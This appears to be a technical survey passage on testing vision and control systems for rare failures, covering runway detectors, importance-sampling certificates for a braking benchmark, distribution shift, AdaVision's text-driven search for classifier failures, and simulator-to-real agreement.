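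A detector can still find many runways beyond the limits that define its domain. Bougacha and colleagues label a second band of positions, which exceed a limit but stay within twice its value. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 57% of the 8,178 runways in this outer band, and one trained on both groups found 95%. The second detector scored lower on the standard measure for the inner domain, 0.63 against 0.70, largely because that measure counted its correct detections in the outer band as false alarms. When those detections weren't penalised, the two scored almost the same. The number of failures near the edge therefore depends heavily on what the tester counts as a failure.

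LARD 2.0 also tests how detectors handle a change in appearance. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same list of aircraft positions with five sources: X-Plane, Microsoft's Flight Simulator and three kinds of satellite imagery. They trained detectors of the same design on different selections of these images and tested each on all five sources, at airports not seen in training. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. Apart from small offsets and some discarded images, the positions were the same across sources, so most of the difference must come from how the scenes look. For the runway study, this means that a failure map made in X-Plane may partly reflect how X-Plane renders scenes, and could look too favourable if the network had also been trained on X-Plane images.

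None of the five sources is a real camera. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used real photographs taken from an aircraft approaching American airports. They trained one detector on 1,000 real daytime images and another on 10,000 daytime images from X-Plane 12, then tested both on 200 real daytime images from eight new airports. The detector trained on real images scored an average precision of 58.6 out of 100, and the one trained on X-Plane images scored 59.0. Training on both sets together gave 65.3. X-Plane images gave a much better result here than in LARD 2.0, but the two studies are hard to compare. The synthetic set here was ten times as large as the real one and covered 199 airports instead of 19. The detector had also been trained on ordinary photographs before it was trained on runways.

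The detector trained on real daytime images fell from 58.6 by day to 15.2 on 200 real night images from the same eight airports. A detector trained on X-Plane images, half of them at night, scored 43.2 on the night images. The simulated nights were evidently close enough to real ones to teach the detector something useful, though it still did much worse than by day. Daylight tests alone would not have revealed the fall to 15.2, and in service only an onboard monitor could have detected it as it happened.

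With real images, someone has to work out where the runway is. Chigot and colleagues calculated its position from GPS data, and they warn that poor calibration or cloud in front of the runway can make the label wrong, so some apparent failures may be labelling errors. In a simulator the position is known exactly, which is one reason Moss and colleagues could count misses automatically over 999 runs. Neither of the later studies flew a set of simulated approaches to see whether the detector failed in the same places, so they show that detectors can transfer between kinds of image, but not that a failure map can.

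## A guaranteed limit on failure probability for a braking system

The runway study estimated a failure probability of 0.0058 but gave no upper limit on it. Dietrich and colleagues follow an adaptive search with a round of purely random tests, which lets them calculate an upper limit at a stated confidence. Their main benchmark is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front, and it includes no camera or vision model. The statistics also apply to vision because the method needs only a yes or a no from each test, which is all the runway detector gives.

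Each test starts two simulated cars at some distance and speed and fails if they collide within ten seconds. A simplified model gives a candidate set of starting conditions from which the rear car should always be able to brake in time. The researchers added random errors to the simulator's acceleration, drag and speed, so some starts in the candidate set end in a collision. The certificate is an upper limit on the probability of a collision when starts are drawn from the test distribution p, which is uniform over the candidate set.

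### Finding the dangerous region

The first stage fits a Gaussian process to the results, with 1 for a collision and 0 for none. It picks most of its tests with a form of the straddle rule, taking the point with the lowest value of

|m(x) − 0.5| − κσ(x),

where m(x) is the prediction, σ(x) is its standard deviation and κ is a constant. With κ = 1, a point on the predicted boundary (m = 0.5) with σ = 0.1 scores −0.1. A point with m = 0.2 and σ = 0.5 scores −0.2, so the search tests that one first. Some tests go to uniformly random points instead, in case the search has settled on one stretch of the boundary and missed another.

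The researchers then take the convex hull of the predicted failures, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. I'll call this learned set R. In the braking benchmark, R is a small area near the edge of the candidate set. It includes some safe starts and leaves out a few that lead to collisions.

This stage does not determine what share of the failures R contains. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that guarantees such a share. A person watches a robot and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The method's region consists of all states within a certain distance of a recorded failure, and the distance is set so that the region contains, say, 90% of future failures on average. With 25 recorded failures, the method can guarantee a share of at most 25/26, or 96%. But the guarantee does not cover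 how often the robot fails, which is what the braking certificate limits.

### New tests from a mixture

The second stage discards the earlier results and draws n new tests from

q(x) = a·s(x) + (1 − a)·p(x),

where s is the uniform distribution over R and a is the share of tests that come from it. Each result gets the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If f(x) is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the weighted result is Z = w(x)f(x), and its expected value is

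∫ (p(x)/q(x)) f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = P(F).

This holds even if the search put R in the wrong place, because the draws from p still reach the failures outside R and the weights still give the right average.

Those draws also keep the weights small. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − a)p(x),

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) ≤ 1/(1 − a).

With a = 0.5, no test can count for more than 2. A failure outside R counts for exactly 2, because only half of the tests can fall there. If s makes a point inside R 200 times as likely as p does, a failure there counts for 1/(0.5 × 200 + 0.5), or about 0.01.

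Statisticians call q a defensive mixture. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) credits Hesterberg with the idea of keeping p in the mixture, and warns that without p, a learned normal distribution can fit its target and still give an estimate with infinite variance. However, *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that a mixture consisting almost entirely of p is close to plain random testing and loses most of the benefit of the search.

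### Why the search results cannot count

The first stage found most of the interesting failures, but its results cannot be used to calculate the bound. Most of its test points have no drawing probability to divide by, and the search chose them based on earlier results, while the bound requires independent tests.

Using the same scenes to fit R and to estimate the failure probability can make the estimate far too low. As an extreme example, suppose a tester draws 1,000 scenes from p, finds six failures and fits R so tightly around them that it contains only 0.01% of p. She then treats the same 1,000 scenes as draws from the mixture, with a = 0.5 and s proportional to p inside R. Because she fitted R to these same failures, each one gets a weight of about 0.0002, and the estimate falls from 0.006 to roughly one in a million.

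If the tests are new, they are independent draws from a known q whatever R the search produced, and the limit is wrong with probability at most β. This holds for every possible R, so it holds for the whole procedure. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) similarly distinguishes the fixed sampling distribution assumed in classical theory from a learned one, which is random. The new draws are independent only given the learned distribution.

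Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured a milder effect of reusing data in systems that answer only when a prediction looks reliable. They wanted to group cases so that as much traffic as possible could be certified. A planner given the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple baseline. Using the same noisy estimates to build and choose plans reduced the gain to 0.5 points, because this favoured plans that looked good by chance. Building plans on one part of the data and choosing among them on another raised the gain to 6.0 points. The certificates always used a separate sample.

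### Deriving the limit

An ordinary binomial limit does not apply to the weighted results, because they are no longer just zeros and ones. Dietrich and colleagues use an inequality that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved for independent results between 0 and 1. Its starting point is Bennett's inequality. Let X̄ be the average of n such results, μ their true mean and V their true variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

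μ ≤ X̄ + √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The tester doesn't know V. Maurer and Pontil therefore also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample variance V̂ satisfies

√V ≤ √V̂ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

Give each statement half of the permitted error, δ = β/2, and write L = ln(2/β). Both then hold together with probability at least 1 − β. Putting the second into the first adds a product of two roots, which is at most 2L/(n − 1). The last term of Bennett's inequality is at most L/(3(n − 1)), and the two add up to 7L/(3(n − 1)):

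μ ≤ X̄ + √(2V̂L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)).

The weighted results lie between 0 and W = 1/(1 − a), so Dietrich and colleagues divide them by W, apply the inequality and multiply everything by W again. The variance term is unchanged when V̂ is the variance of the weighted results, but the last term picks up a factor of W:

P(F) ≤ ε = Z̄ + √(2V̂L/n) + 7LW/(3(n − 1)).

The square root applies only to the variance term. A poor learned set increases that term because a few failures outside R have much higher weights than the rest. This raises the limit, but the limit remains valid at the same confidence.

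A tighter inequality is possible. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), splitting the error into equal halves makes the interval about 11% longer than necessary when the sample is large and β = 0.05.

### The two benchmarks

In the braking benchmark, a separate run of 100 million random tests put the true failure probability at 0.00845. Dietrich and colleagues plotted their limit and the ordinary binomial limit against the number of tests, n. The weighted estimate's margin shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the binomial margin roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the margin therefore took about twice as many tests with the weighted estimate and four times as many with the binomial one. The choice of a made almost no difference to this rate.

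The second benchmark is a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, with a 12-dimensional state. It has to rise above 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above that height and never exceed 1.5 metres during a five-second flight. With a million tests, a = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the weighted limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit 0.0143. The true value, again from 100 million random tests, was about 0.0137.

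The weighted limit was clearly closer to the true failure probability, but the practical gain is small. A million random flights would contain about 13,700 failures, so ordinary testing would find failures too. The reported limit of 0.0138 is also slightly lower than expected. By the formula above, an average run with these settings gives about 0.0139 even if R matches the failure region perfectly, and according to the paper R missed some failures, so part of the gain may be luck or rounding.

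Both comparisons also omit the tests used to locate R, which do not count towards n. If a tester can run only a small number of tests, this search leaves fewer for the certificate.

### How many tests the method needs

To apply the formula with a smaller budget, suppose the runway detector's true failure probability is 0.0058 and the search has identified the failure region exactly. Let s draw from that region in the same proportions as p, with a = 0.5 and β = 0.05.

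About half of the tests now fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0058/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0058), or about 0.0115, so the average comes out at 0.0058. The variance of the weighted results is only 0.000033. For 999 tests, the limit is

0.0058 + 0.0005 + 0.0172 = 0.0235.

Plain random testing gives a better limit of 0.0118, half the weighted limit, because it would produce about six failures in 999 tests. This is the exact binomial limit, which Priye and colleagues also use, and it is the failure rate at which six or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) expresses the result of such a test as a beta distribution, whose 95% point is the same number.

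Nearly all of the weighted limit's excess comes from its last term. The formula allows for failures outside R with a weight of 2, although in this example there are none. Reducing a doesn't solve the problem. Even with W at its minimum of 1, the last term is 0.0086, which together with the estimate of 0.0058 already exceeds the binomial limit. The weighted method needs more tests to catch up:

| Tests | Weighted limit | Binomial limit |
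|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.0235 | 0.0118 |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0072 |
| 20,000 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| 100,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0062 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00583 | 0.00593 |

These figures assume that each campaign produces the expected number of failures. The weighted limit becomes the tighter one at a little over 20,000 tests. Its rapid 1/n improvement is temporary, because half of the tests still come from p and almost all of those succeed, which keeps the variance above zero. After about 1.2 million tests, the variance term is the larger one, and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n again.

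The advantage also depends on a very good learned set. Suppose R contains only four fifths of the failure probability. Failures outside R then occur in about one test in 1,700, each with a weight of 2, and the variance rises about seventyfold. At 95% confidence and a = 0.5, the weighted limit stays above the binomial one however many tests the tester runs. With a = 0.1, it would eventually fall below the binomial limit, but only after about 145,000 tests. This may be why Dietrich and colleagues chose a = 0.15 for the quadrotor, where they describe a as balancing efficient sampling against inaccuracy in the surrogate.

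For a budget of 999 tests, a variant of the random check suggested for the runway map gives a tighter limit than either one in the table. If the tester draws all 999 tests from p and none fails outside R, the rule of three limits the probability of such failures to 0.0030. Adding the probability of R itself, 0.0058, gives a limit of 0.0088 on P(F). The limit is looser if R contains many safe scenes, because the method counts all of them as failures.

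Whichever method she uses, she needs many cases to guarantee a limit close to the true failure probability. Priye and colleagues give an example in which 50 groups of cases must each be certified to have an error rate of at most 10%. If the true rate is 5%, each group needs 450 cases for an 80% chance of certification. If the true rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407.

### When the frequencies change

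Every limit so far applies to one test distribution. For the braking system, p gives equal weight to all starting conditions in the candidate set, but in real traffic some are more likely than others. A failure probability of 0.00845 is therefore roughly the share of the candidate set that is dangerous. The failure rate on the road could be much lower if drivers usually keep well away from the edge of the set, or higher if they often drive near it.

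The detector in the earlier example fails exactly when the glide slope exceeds 4.5 degrees. Its failure probability is 0.00135 when the glide slope has a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. At an airport where the mean is 3.5 degrees and the standard deviation is the same, the failure probability is 0.0228, about 17 times as high. A certified limit of 0.002 would be correct for the first airport but far too low for the second.

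If the tester knows both distributions, she can correct for the change. Dividing the new normal density by the old one gives the weight

p′(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 6.5).

An approach at 3.25 degrees has a weight of 1, and one at 4.5 degrees has a weight of about 12. With these weights, the weighted average over p converges to 0.0228 as the number of tests grows.

The 999 old tests drawn from p are far too few. On average, only about 1.3 of them fail. The standard error of the reweighted estimate is about 0.021, almost as large as the estimate, and the old tests give only about as much precision as 50 new ones drawn at the second airport. The weight reaches about 1,800 at 7 degrees, the end of the tested range. With W = 1,800, the last term of the guaranteed bound is over 15, which is meaningless as a limit on a probability. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 1.5 million tests.

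With a good learned set, the correction needs far fewer tests. Suppose half of the original tests came from a uniform distribution between 4.5 and 7 degrees. Steep approaches were then common in those tests, so they need only small weights at the second airport. The largest weight is about 24, at angles just below 4.5 degrees, and the last term is about 0.01 at 20,000 tests. The cap of 1/(1 − a) holds only for the original p, so the tester has to calculate the new maximum weight from the densities.

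Planning for the second airport in advance is better still. If a quarter of the tests come from each airport's distribution and half from the learned set, no weight exceeds 4 for either airport, and the last term at 20,000 tests is only 0.0017. One campaign can cover several airports this way if the tester divides β among them, which raises L from 3.7 to 6.7 for 20 airports.

### A bound that needs no weights

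The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. The failure region is one such set, so

P′(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(p, p′).

The bound requires no new tests and no knowledge of where the failures are. For the two airports, the distance is 0.38, so the new failure probability is at most about 0.384. The true value is 0.0228.

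The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst possible failure region, which here is all approaches above 3.25 degrees. That region contains 69% of landings at the second airport and 31% at the first. The real failure region is far out in the tail, where the difference between the airports is much smaller. The added term would stay below 0.001 only if the average glide slope changed by no more than about a thousandth of a degree.

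For mild changes, a limit on the weights is more useful. If no scene becomes more than twice as common, the failure probability can at most double, so an old limit of 0.0118 becomes 0.0236. The tester needs some evidence that no scene's frequency has more than doubled, but she doesn't need to know the exact new frequencies. The two airports in the example don't meet this condition.

### Changes that these repairs cannot handle

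Reweighting fails under a support shift because the old tests could not have sampled the new inputs. The total variation bound still holds because it in effect allows for failure on every new input. If 5% of landings are outside the old range, the bound adds at least 0.05 to the limit, which usually makes the limit too high for a safety case.

Neither repair works for an appearance shift. Such a shift leaves all the weights at 1 and the total variation distance at 0, so both calculations return the old limit even though the failure region may have moved. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs the most extreme case, in which the inputs keep the same uniform distribution but every correct answer changes, and the error rate can go from 0 to 1.

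The braking certificate has the same weakness, because it limits the probability of a collision in the simulator. One of the paper's four researchers works at DNV, an assurance company. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the right operating distribution and on a simulator or test setup that resembles the real system closely enough.

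Sometimes the new frequencies are unknown. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) deals with power grids, where operators check whether the network can survive the loss of any one component. The controller's own decisions change which grid states occur, so the weights can't be estimated from past data. Instead, the method takes a new sample from the states that occur in deployment.

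A fresh sample would work for the runway detector too. If 999 random approaches at the second airport produced 23 misses, the binomial limit would be about 0.032, without weights or assumptions about the first airport. If the approaches are real flights with camera images, the limit also covers the change in appearance. Such a sample requires hundreds of independent approaches, though, and a map of failures found in simulation can reduce that number only if the real detector fails in the same places.

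## Image classifiers searched by text description

The runway and braking tests both started from a short list of numbers that described each scene. No such list exists for a classifier that has to name the object in any photograph. A banana can appear in a fruit salad, in a cartoon or next to a smoothie, and nobody can write down parameters that generate all these pictures, or say how often each occurs in use. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that uses words instead. It takes a description, called a topic, such as "banana on kitchen countertop" and searches for photographs that match it. A topic is a bug if the classifier fails on it far more often than on images in general. The classifiers tested in the paper are now old, but newer methods face the same statistical problems.

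### From a phrase to a group of failures

AdaVision searches for images using CLIP, a model that turns text and images into vectors (lists of numbers) so that a caption's vector is close to those of the pictures it describes. Given a text description, AdaVision retrieves the closest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. It then runs the classifier on them, and the tester marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.

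One tester in the study found the topic "banana on kitchen countertop". The classifier, ViT-H/14, is a large network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. It often labeled pictures of countertops "microwave". A label passed if it named any object in the picture, so "microwave" was a failure only if the picture contained no microwave. The rounds below follow the paper's algorithm, but the numbers are invented.

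In round 1, the tester labels five images. Four are passes, each with 80% confidence, and one is a failure, with 90% confidence in "microwave". For round 2, AdaVision draws three of these images, with repeats allowed, in proportion to 1 − ys. Here s is the classifier's confidence, and y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The failure scores 1.9 and each pass 0.2, so the failure has a 70% chance in each draw and a 97% chance of coming up at least once. AdaVision averages the three image vectors with random weights to get v. It then searches from a point on the arc between v and the vector t of the phrase:

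q = [sin((1 − λ)θ) v + sin(λθ) t] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between v and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 brings back images that match the phrase, and a value near 0 brings back images that resemble the failure.

AdaVision drops any result whose vector nearly matches that of an earlier test. A small classifier, fitted to the labels so far, ranks likely failures first. The classifier is the search's surrogate model, and the retrieval step is its acquisition rule. The tester labels ten more images and finds six failures. She can rename the topic to fit what the failures have in common, or run another round. When she has enough failures, the language model GPT-3 can suggest other topics, for example by listing unexpected places to see a banana.

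### The user study

Gao and colleagues asked 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field to look for bugs in three strong systems. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight tested a captioning model. Each person did one 15-to-20-minute round with AdaVision and another with a plain CLIP search. Of the 40, 28 found a bug with AdaVision and 16 found one with the plain search. They also found nearly twice as many failing images with AdaVision. One bug they found was that Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

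The plain search also lacked the GPT-3 suggestions and the automatic sorting, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptive retrieval. A separate experiment isolated retrieval by having one of the researchers label the first 100 images from each method on 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana". Adaptive retrieval found more failures once it had a few to start from.

AdaVision's user study counted a topic as a bug once the tester had found eight or ten failures in it, depending on the task, whether that took 20 images or 200. The bug counts show that AdaVision helps people find failures quickly, but they don't show how often the model fails on any topic.

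### Failure rates on fresh images

In the worked example, the classifier failed on 7 of the 15 labelled images, or 47%. Suppose 1,000 images match the topic and the classifier fails on 100 of them, so the true failure rate is 10%. The tester saw a much higher rate because AdaVision steered the second round towards her first failure and put likely failures at the top of the list.

Choosing the worst topics adds another bias. Suppose a tester tries 30 topics, labels ten random images for each, and the classifier fails on exactly 10% of every topic. There is an 89% chance that at least one topic will show three or more failures. If she reports only that topic, she will put its failure rate at 30% or more, though the true rate is 10%.

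Testing on new images corrects both errors. The tester fixes the description first, then labels new images that match it, whether or not they look like failures. If 14 of 50 randomly chosen matching images fail, the estimated failure rate is 28%, with a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 42%.

Gao and colleagues did nearly this for 30 topics in six ImageNet categories. They labelled the first 50 matching images that CLIP retrieved for each description, leaving out any the testers had already seen. For comparison, they used Domino, an automatic method that clusters a model's validation images, giving extra weight to the model's errors, and writes a caption for each cluster. They also tested ResNet-50, an older classifier, on the AdaVision topics people had found with ViT-H/14.

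| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate of ViT-H/14 | Failure rate of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics describe real weaknesses, and most of them were also hard for a classifier that the testers had never searched. A description that hasn't been tested on new images may not identify a real weakness. For example, Domino gave the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" to a cluster chosen for its errors, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it, because the caption described the pictures in the cluster but not what made them difficult.

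The comparison favours AdaVision in some ways. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, so a classifier with 90% accuracy leaves Domino about five errors to divide among five clusters. AdaVision had five billion images and 20 minutes of a person's judgement per category, and one of the researchers did the testing for two of the six categories. But the table favours Domino by leaving out its captions that were nonsensical or described the wrong object, which were 62% of the template captions and 33% of those from the captioning model.

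The 50 images are the ones closest to the phrase in CLIP's vector space, not a random sample of the topic, so they probably show typical examples. A classifier could do better or worse on unusual pictures that fit the same words, and the interval in the example above would not account for that difference.

ViT-H/14 failed 23% of the time on images from Google's image search, against 27% on a set of images of the same topics from LAION-5B. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on LAION-5B. Both sources are pictures from the web, though, and photographs from a shop's camera or a robot could differ much more.

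### Training on the failures

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 (trained it a little further) on 20 images from each of the 30 topics. Accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. To check whether the classifier had merely learned to label every countertop "banana", they also tested it on 19 related topics with different correct answers, such as microwaves in kitchens, and accuracy did not fall noticeably.

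Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary pictures from the six categories raised accuracy on the failing topics to 82.5%, so more than half of the improvement required no knowledge of where the classifier failed. The other 8.7 percentage points came from using AdaVision's pictures.

For the same six categories, the researchers found 12 more failing topics that the first list had missed, including curling brooms on ice and lemons on waffles. ViT-H/14 failed on these 39% of the time before fine-tuning, more often than on the original 30 topics. After fine-tuning on the original topics, it still failed on 25% of images from the new topics.

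### What the search leaves out

AdaVision can find a failure only if the collection contains an image that triggers it and CLIP retrieves that image. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may be unsuitable for medical or satellite images, and that CLIP probably represents them less well. Even in everyday scenes, CLIP has trouble with long descriptions that involve several one-way relations, such as who is holding what. Gao and colleagues had to drop three of Domino's sensible captions from the comparison, including one about a primate and a broom, because they found no matching images. The method gives no failure rate for such topics.

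CLIP also determines which images count as similar. *HiBug2* (2025), which presents a later method for finding failing groups, describes a problem it calls entanglement. CLIP's vectors mix many properties of an image, so it is difficult to group images by the one property that matters for a task. If ViT-H/14 fails because of a detail that barely affects the CLIP vector, CLIP similarity can't guide the search toward more such failures. AdaVision's filter for near-duplicates can even remove the informative image, since two images may have almost the same CLIP vector while the tested classifier gets only one of them right.

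A list of failing topics therefore doesn't show how often a classifier fails on other images. Suppose the 30 topics make up 2% of the images a classifier receives in deployment, and it fails on 28% of those. They contribute about 0.6 percentage points to its failure probability. The other 98% of images could contribute anything from 0 to 98 points, and a longer search that finds nothing new would not narrow that range. A random sample of deployment images would narrow it. If 300 such images contained no failures outside the listed topics, the rule of three would limit the contribution of those failures to 1 percentage point.

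The 2% is also an assumption, because nobody knows how often each topic occurs in use, and how often it appears on the web is a poor substitute. If only the topic frequencies change, the tester can reweight the topics' failure rates, but the failure rate on the remaining images stays as uncertain as before.

### Benchmarks with known failing groups

Researchers call such groups error slices, and most newer methods find them automatically. To score a method, researchers need data whose failing groups are already known. The score again tests the claim of region recovery, and as with the toy problems in the runway study, the true region is known only because the benchmark's designers defined it.

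In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark at Apple for object detection and segmentation. They ran five models on about 12,000 images, and three experts defined 42 failing groups from the errors. Annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to which group. The team's method uses a language model to propose causes of the errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits the description. It keeps a proposal if the error rate rises with that score. On the detection tasks, its Precision@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked results that belong to the group, was 0.73, against 0.63 for a competing method.

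Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 groups. This makes scoring cleaner, but it also removes every failure that the experts had not defined, so a method that could discover unexpected weaknesses would get no credit for that ability. The score of 0.73 therefore measures how well the method recovers known groups, not how many unknown ones it would find in a new model.

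The method's test also has a selection problem. It sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors in many small windows, which may contain as few as five objects, and keeps the steepest slope. The steepest of many noisy slopes will usually be too steep, for the same reason that the worst of 30 topics looks worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues also offer a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation, but testing many proposals still produces some false positives.

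Older benchmarks can mislabel groups as failing. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examines dcbench, a set of 886 test problems with predefined failing groups. On a number of these groups, the model being tested did better than its overall average, so the researchers kept only the worst group in each problem.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object to explanations that come from a separate language model, such as the broom caption, because these have no direct connection to how the tested model reached its answer. Their alternative applies to classifiers that first predict named properties, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then use only those to choose the answer. The method changes one predicted property at a time, measures how much the answer changes, and groups errors that have the same faulty properties. They report that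 it recovers well-known biases better than earlier methods do. But it analyses errors in an existing validation set, so it can explain only failures that the set contains. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this criticism of the field as a whole.

### One surrogate for the average and the failures

AdaVision finds failures but gives no average failure rate. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) finds failures and estimates their average rate with one Gaussian process, the type of surrogate that the runway study used. It describes each test input by the scores other models received on it, instead of by angle and distance. Two inputs are close together if the same models tend to fail on both, so a new model's result on one input also helps predict its results on related inputs.

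ProEval estimates the average by averaging the surrogate's predictions for every input in the benchmark, tested or not. It chooses each test to reduce the uncertainty of that average as much as possible. To find failures, it considers only inputs where failure looks likely and picks the one with the least certain prediction. Tests chosen this way fail much more often, but this does not inflate the average, because ProEval does not calculate it from the share of tests that failed.

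Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer tests than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true average. Two of their benchmarks included images. Using 1% of the questions in GQA, a set of questions about pictures, the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for random sampling. These results relied on the scores of other models on the same questions. When the surrogate used embeddings of the inputs instead, the error on GQA ranged from 1.6 to 17.7 points, depending on the setting. A team with a new collection of photographs and no earlier results would have to rely on this weaker method.

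Results from earlier models can also mislead if the new model fails on different inputs. ProEval groups earlier models by their patterns of errors and uses only those that resemble the new one. If the group has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. In one of the paper's comparisons, using a poorly matched earlier model multiplied the estimate's error by up to 100.

The paper's theorem assumes that all models' scores come from the same Gaussian process, and it limits how far ProEval's estimate can be from the one a perfectly known process would give. The true failure rate could be further away, so the theorem does not provide a confidence guarantee for the estimate. The limit is very loose unless there are more earlier models than test inputs. With 16 earlier models, 1,000 inputs, ten results and 95% confidence, its main factor is over 1,000, although scores lie between 0 and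 1.

Huang and colleagues tested ProEval's failure search only on text. On a set of reasoning questions, the model failed on 48% of the inputs that ProEval selected and 17% of those chosen at random. Using the 48% as the model's failure rate would overstate it almost threefold.

### Rendered scenes in a real car

Engineers who can build their own scenes can search over scene parameters instead of text descriptions. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about camera images of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. They described each scene by 19 features, including the driver's height, the lighting and the position of a suitcase, and rendered it with 3D software. A genetic algorithm then combined and altered the scenes that had produced the most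 wrong answers.

A test failed if the model got any feature wrong. For the lighter of two BMW prototypes, 62% of the scenes from the search failed, against 30% of random scenes. The paper's headline tenfold improvement comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash under a more lenient criterion, where 15.2% of the search's scenes failed, against 1.5% of random ones. For these question-answering tasks, random testing found almost all the same clusters of failures as the search, so the search mainly found more examples of the same kinds. Neither rate predicts how often the system would fail on the road, because even in the random scenes, the frequency of each combination of features isn't based on how people sit in cars.

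To check the rendered results, Sorokin and colleagues recreated 53 of the scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a doll for the baby. They chose both passing and failing scenes at random from tests of the lighter BMW prototype. Three annotators agreed that every photograph showed the same scene as its rendered version. The prototype processed each image three times, and the researchers compared its majority answers for the photograph and the rendered version on 12 features. In 89% of these comparisons, the prototype was right on both images or wrong on both.

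They conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to the real car. The 89% doesn't establish this, because it is the share of all comparisons that agreed, not the share of rendered failures that recurred. Most of the agreement could come from easy questions that the system answered correctly both times. The 53 scenes and 12 features give 636 comparisons, of which about 70 disagreed. Suppose the system got 38 answers wrong on the rendered images. If it got all 38 right on the photographs but got 32 others wrong, the agreement would still be 89%, though no failure had carried over. The agreement would also be 89% if all 38 failures had recurred and the photographs had added 70 new ones.

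Agreement on single features also overstates agreement on whole scenes. If each feature disagreed independently 11% of the time, all 12 would match in only about a quarter of the scenes. The real share is probably higher, because the disagreements were concentrated in a few situations. The system often misclassified seat belts worn over a black shirt and suitcases partly hidden by the front seats, while classifications of emotion, gender and phone use disagreed in only 2% of comparisons. A tester who wants to use the rendered failures as a guide to the real car needs to know what share of the wrong answers on rendered images were also wrong on the matching photographs.

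## Failures found in simulation and checked on the real system

The in-car study didn't report what share of simulated failures recur in reality. That share matters whenever engineers test a proxy (a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator) instead of the target (the system whose failures they care about). If most proxy failures recur on the target, engineers can search for failures on the proxy and confirm them with a few expensive tests on the target. They also need to know how often the target fails where the proxy passed, because a search based on the proxy will rarely cover those cases.

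As in the in-car study, a high rate of agreement is not enough to answer either question. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one, using two automated driving systems. The detailed simulator took the place of a real car. The simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other. However, both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so nearly all of the agreement was on scenarios that passed. By the paper's figures, the fast simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures found in the detailed one.

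Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict where the two simulators would agree. They used the fast simulator in those cases and the detailed one everywhere else. This search found 2.1 times as many failures on average as an equally long search that used only the detailed simulator. But when they reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in an emergency-braking task and 16% in a highway task.

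### Using a proxy to choose target tests

In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) aim to find many different failures with a fixed number of tests on the target system. They use a proxy to choose those tests, without assuming that the proxy's failures also occur on the target. Every test returns a failure score, and a scene counts as a failure if its average score on the target reaches a threshold γ.

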